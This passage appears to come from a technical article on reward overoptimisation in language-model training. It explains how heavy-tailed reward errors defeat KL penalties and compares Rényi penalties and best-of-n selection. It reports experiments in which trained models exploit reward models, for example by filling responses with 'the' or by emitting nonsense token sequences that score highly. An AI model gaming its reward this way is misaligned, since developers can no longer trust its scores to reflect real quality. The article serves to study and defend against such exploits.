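where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the trained model's own responses. For example, a model that drops half of the original's responses (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The penalty is meant to keep the model near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true quality began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

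The penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed across the responses that the model could write.

### Why a rare shift costs so little

Suppose the original model's responses score above t with probability 1/t², a power law with a finite mean but infinite variance. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. Raising that chance to 1 in 1,000, without otherwise changing the relative probabilities, produces a KL divergence of

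0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

The log-ratio for the extreme responses is 11.5, but it has a weight of only 0.001 in the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. The average reward rises by at least 10 (about 20 with this tail), because one response in 1,000 now scores above 10,000. If the rewards were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise their average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

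The shift takes even less KL divergence at higher thresholds. The table lists the divergence, in nats, from raising the chance of a score above t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward in every case.

| Original chance of a score above t | t = 10,000 | t = 1 million | t = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.0105 | 0.00015 | 0.000002 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.092 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
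| exp(−t) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50,000 | 5 million | 500 million |

A limit on the KL divergence from the original model also limits the average reward if the reward is light-tailed, meaning that its tail is no heavier than exponential. The possible gain in average reward then shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection fails for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. For any chosen reward level and any positive KL limit, some distribution has an average reward above that level and a divergence below that limit. A finite variance doesn't prevent this, as the second row shows.

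The result applies to language models because they generate a response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can assign a probability to each complete response and then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution.

If true utility is light-tailed but the reward error is heavy-tailed, a model can have an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and almost the same utility. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

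The formula behind DPO fails for the same reason. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the formula's factor e^(r/β) has an infinite average at every β, so the probabilities can't be rescaled to sum to one and no best model exists. The theorem doesn't cover Cauchy rewards because even the original model's average reward is undefined.

### When the errors are light-tailed

The penalty works much better if utility and error are independent and both have tails like a normal distribution's. Since the reward is utility plus error, e^(r/β) is the product of one factor for each, and the best model raises utility exactly as it would without the error. If the standard deviation is 2 for utility and 1 for error, setting β to 1 raises average utility by 4 and average error by 1.

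Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. They state this result for all light tails, but it holds only for tails lighter than every exponential. With an exponentially distributed error, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite when β is small enough, and again there is no best model.

The tails also matter if a developer accepts any response that scores above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is subexponential and its tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average utility of the accepted responses returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises. By the single-big-jump principle, a huge score then almost always comes from a huge error, so it provides almost no information about utility. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, the average utility increases without limit as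 the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how well the score tracks utility among the highest-scoring options. When the overall correlation is 0.99, the correlation among top options remains useful down to roughly the top 1 in 50 billion if errors are normal, but can become negative if they follow a power law. In the power-law case, they warn against selecting fewer than the top 14%.

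### When the error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and utility probably aren't independent in practice. In their example, utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if utility lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet nearly all very high scores come from mediocre responses, because only those have errors. As selection gets stricter, average utility approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because higher utility within that range still makes a high score more likely. With either limit, utility eventually stops improving.

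Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when utility and error are jointly normal. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average utility is about

m · [Var(utility) + Cov(utility, error)] / Var(reward).

Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe, because raising the threshold can lower average utility when the error varies more than utility does. For example, with variances of 1 for utility and 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, raising the threshold by one point lowers average utility by 0.25. If utility varies more than the error, raising the threshold increases average utility whatever the covariance.

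The result is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where utility is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and responses with low utility tend to have larger errors. If the smallest error is 1 and the tail index is 2, responses that score above 100 have an average utility of about 0.0001, close to the minimum of zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that utility can fall without limit if worse responses have heavier-tailed errors, even when the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of utility.

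Dependence could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though the reward models measured so far look mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but they also suggest OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models.

### Would training find the extreme responses?

The theorems show that a harmful model with low drift exists, but training may never reach it. A policy gradient can reinforce only the responses that the model writes. In the 1/t² example, a million responses from the original model would have about a 1% chance of including one that scores above 10,000.

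High-scoring text can be much harder for the model to produce than that. When Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that the Starling reward model overrated, the highest-scoring one received about 2.2. Llama 7B-chat would write it with a probability of around e^(−1340). Training the model to write it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

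Training can still find an extreme error if smaller errors lead towards it. Kwa and colleagues showed this by training Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

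Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training does not necessarily produce a model with little drift. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve utility. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on the KL divergence. Once a few exploits supply most of the reward, improving ordinary responses adds little to it. Training would then increase the reward more by making the exploits more extreme, even if ordinary responses got worse.

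The theorem does not apply when rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0105 can raise the average by at most 0.07. The bound must apply to each response, as PAR's sigmoid does, because a sigmoid applied to the average reward would still let extreme rewards drive up that average. The bound must also be tight enough, since a cap of 100,000 would reduce the gain in the 1/t² example only from about 20 to 19.

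### A steeper penalty

In their work on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α, where α is above 1:

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log( average of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^α over the original model's responses ).

It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At higher orders, the power greatly increases the penalty for making a rare response much more likely. The table compares several orders for the 1/t² reward, again with the chance of a score above t raised to 10/t.

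| Order | t = 10,000 | t = 1 million | t = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0105 | 0.00015 | 0.000002 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

Heavier-tailed rewards need a higher α. A limit on D_α also limits the average reward if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Zhang and colleagues' formula for the best model requires the same moment to be finite. The required order falls from 3 at α = 1.5 to 2 at α = 2 and about 1.1 at α = 10. No α is enough for Cauchy rewards, which lack even a finite first moment.

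For α = 2 and a reward with standard deviation s, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to s · √(e^D − 1), where D is the divergence. If the reward follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of at most 0.17. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the gain could be arbitrarily large.

The best model under a Rényi limit also treats high scores differently. It multiplies each response's original probability by a number proportional to

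(r − c)^(1/(α − 1)) if r is above a cutoff c, and by 0 otherwise.

Suppose two responses score 10 and 100 points above the cutoff. With α = 2, the second response's multiplier is 10 times the first's. Under a KL penalty with β = 10, it would be about 8,100 times the first's.

Zhang and colleagues' main guarantee covers the family of exp(−(x/K)^θ) tails from the first section. It limits the gain in average reward to

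C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c′)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C is a scale for the reward and c′ depends on α and θ. This includes heavy tails such as exp(−√t), for which KL fails, but excludes every power law and therefore all Student-t distributions, including the Cauchy.

The bound is very loose. With α = 2 and θ = ½, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 335C even when the model hasn't changed and the true gain is zero. The theorem rules out an infinite gain, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a sensible limit on drift. It also bounds only the gain in score, and doesn't show that this gain reflects real utility.

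A loose limit on drift can fail to protect against extreme reward errors, whatever order of divergence is used to measure the drift. If the original model writes the highest-scoring responses with a total probability of 1 in 100 million, a limit of about 18.4 nats allows the trained model to write only those responses.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, which chooses the highest-scoring of n responses, can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. With the 1/t² reward and n = 1,000, it raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100,000, with a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. The reweighting described earlier raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats.

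Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the tails they cover, the average winning score grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). When n rises from 1,000 to a million, the average winning score rises from about 58 to 209 under the exp(−√t) tail, and from about 56 to 1,772 under the 1/t² tail, which their theorem excludes.

Utility can fall even when the score grows slowly. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. Utility had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The error had a standard deviation of 1 where its variance was finite. With normal errors, the selected sample's utility kept rising with n. They also paired each utility distribution with three other error distributions: lognormal, and Student-t with three or five degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations,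 utility peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has no finite mean, selection hardly improved utility at any n.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using scores from a small reward model. A stronger reward model, not used in training, served as a proxy for true quality on 128 test prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

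With the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the model drifted, but the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score typically rose and then levelled off.

This result is encouraging, but every run used a β of 1. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so for the same change in the model, higher-order penalties were at least as strong as lower-order ones. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. The training method may have weakened the test too, because GRPO's standard normalisation limits every advantage to 1.7 in the groups of four responses used here.

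A second experiment added random noise to the scores, drawn from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution shifted to have mean zero. Training was stable with orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but the experiment included no KL run for comparison and did not test persistent error.

The third experiment used a reward model's own weaknesses. Language models represent tokens as numbers, and different models number them differently. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts and passed its token numbers directly to a Skywork reward model built on Llama. Qwen could therefore earn high scores with sequences that decoded to nonsense. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the decoded text but didn't influence training.

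Under the KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising while the OpenAssistant score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise and then level off. Unlike the first two experiments, this one produced extreme scores without using a formula to alter the reward. But β was again 1 throughout, and the measure of quality was another reward model, which has persistent errors of its own.
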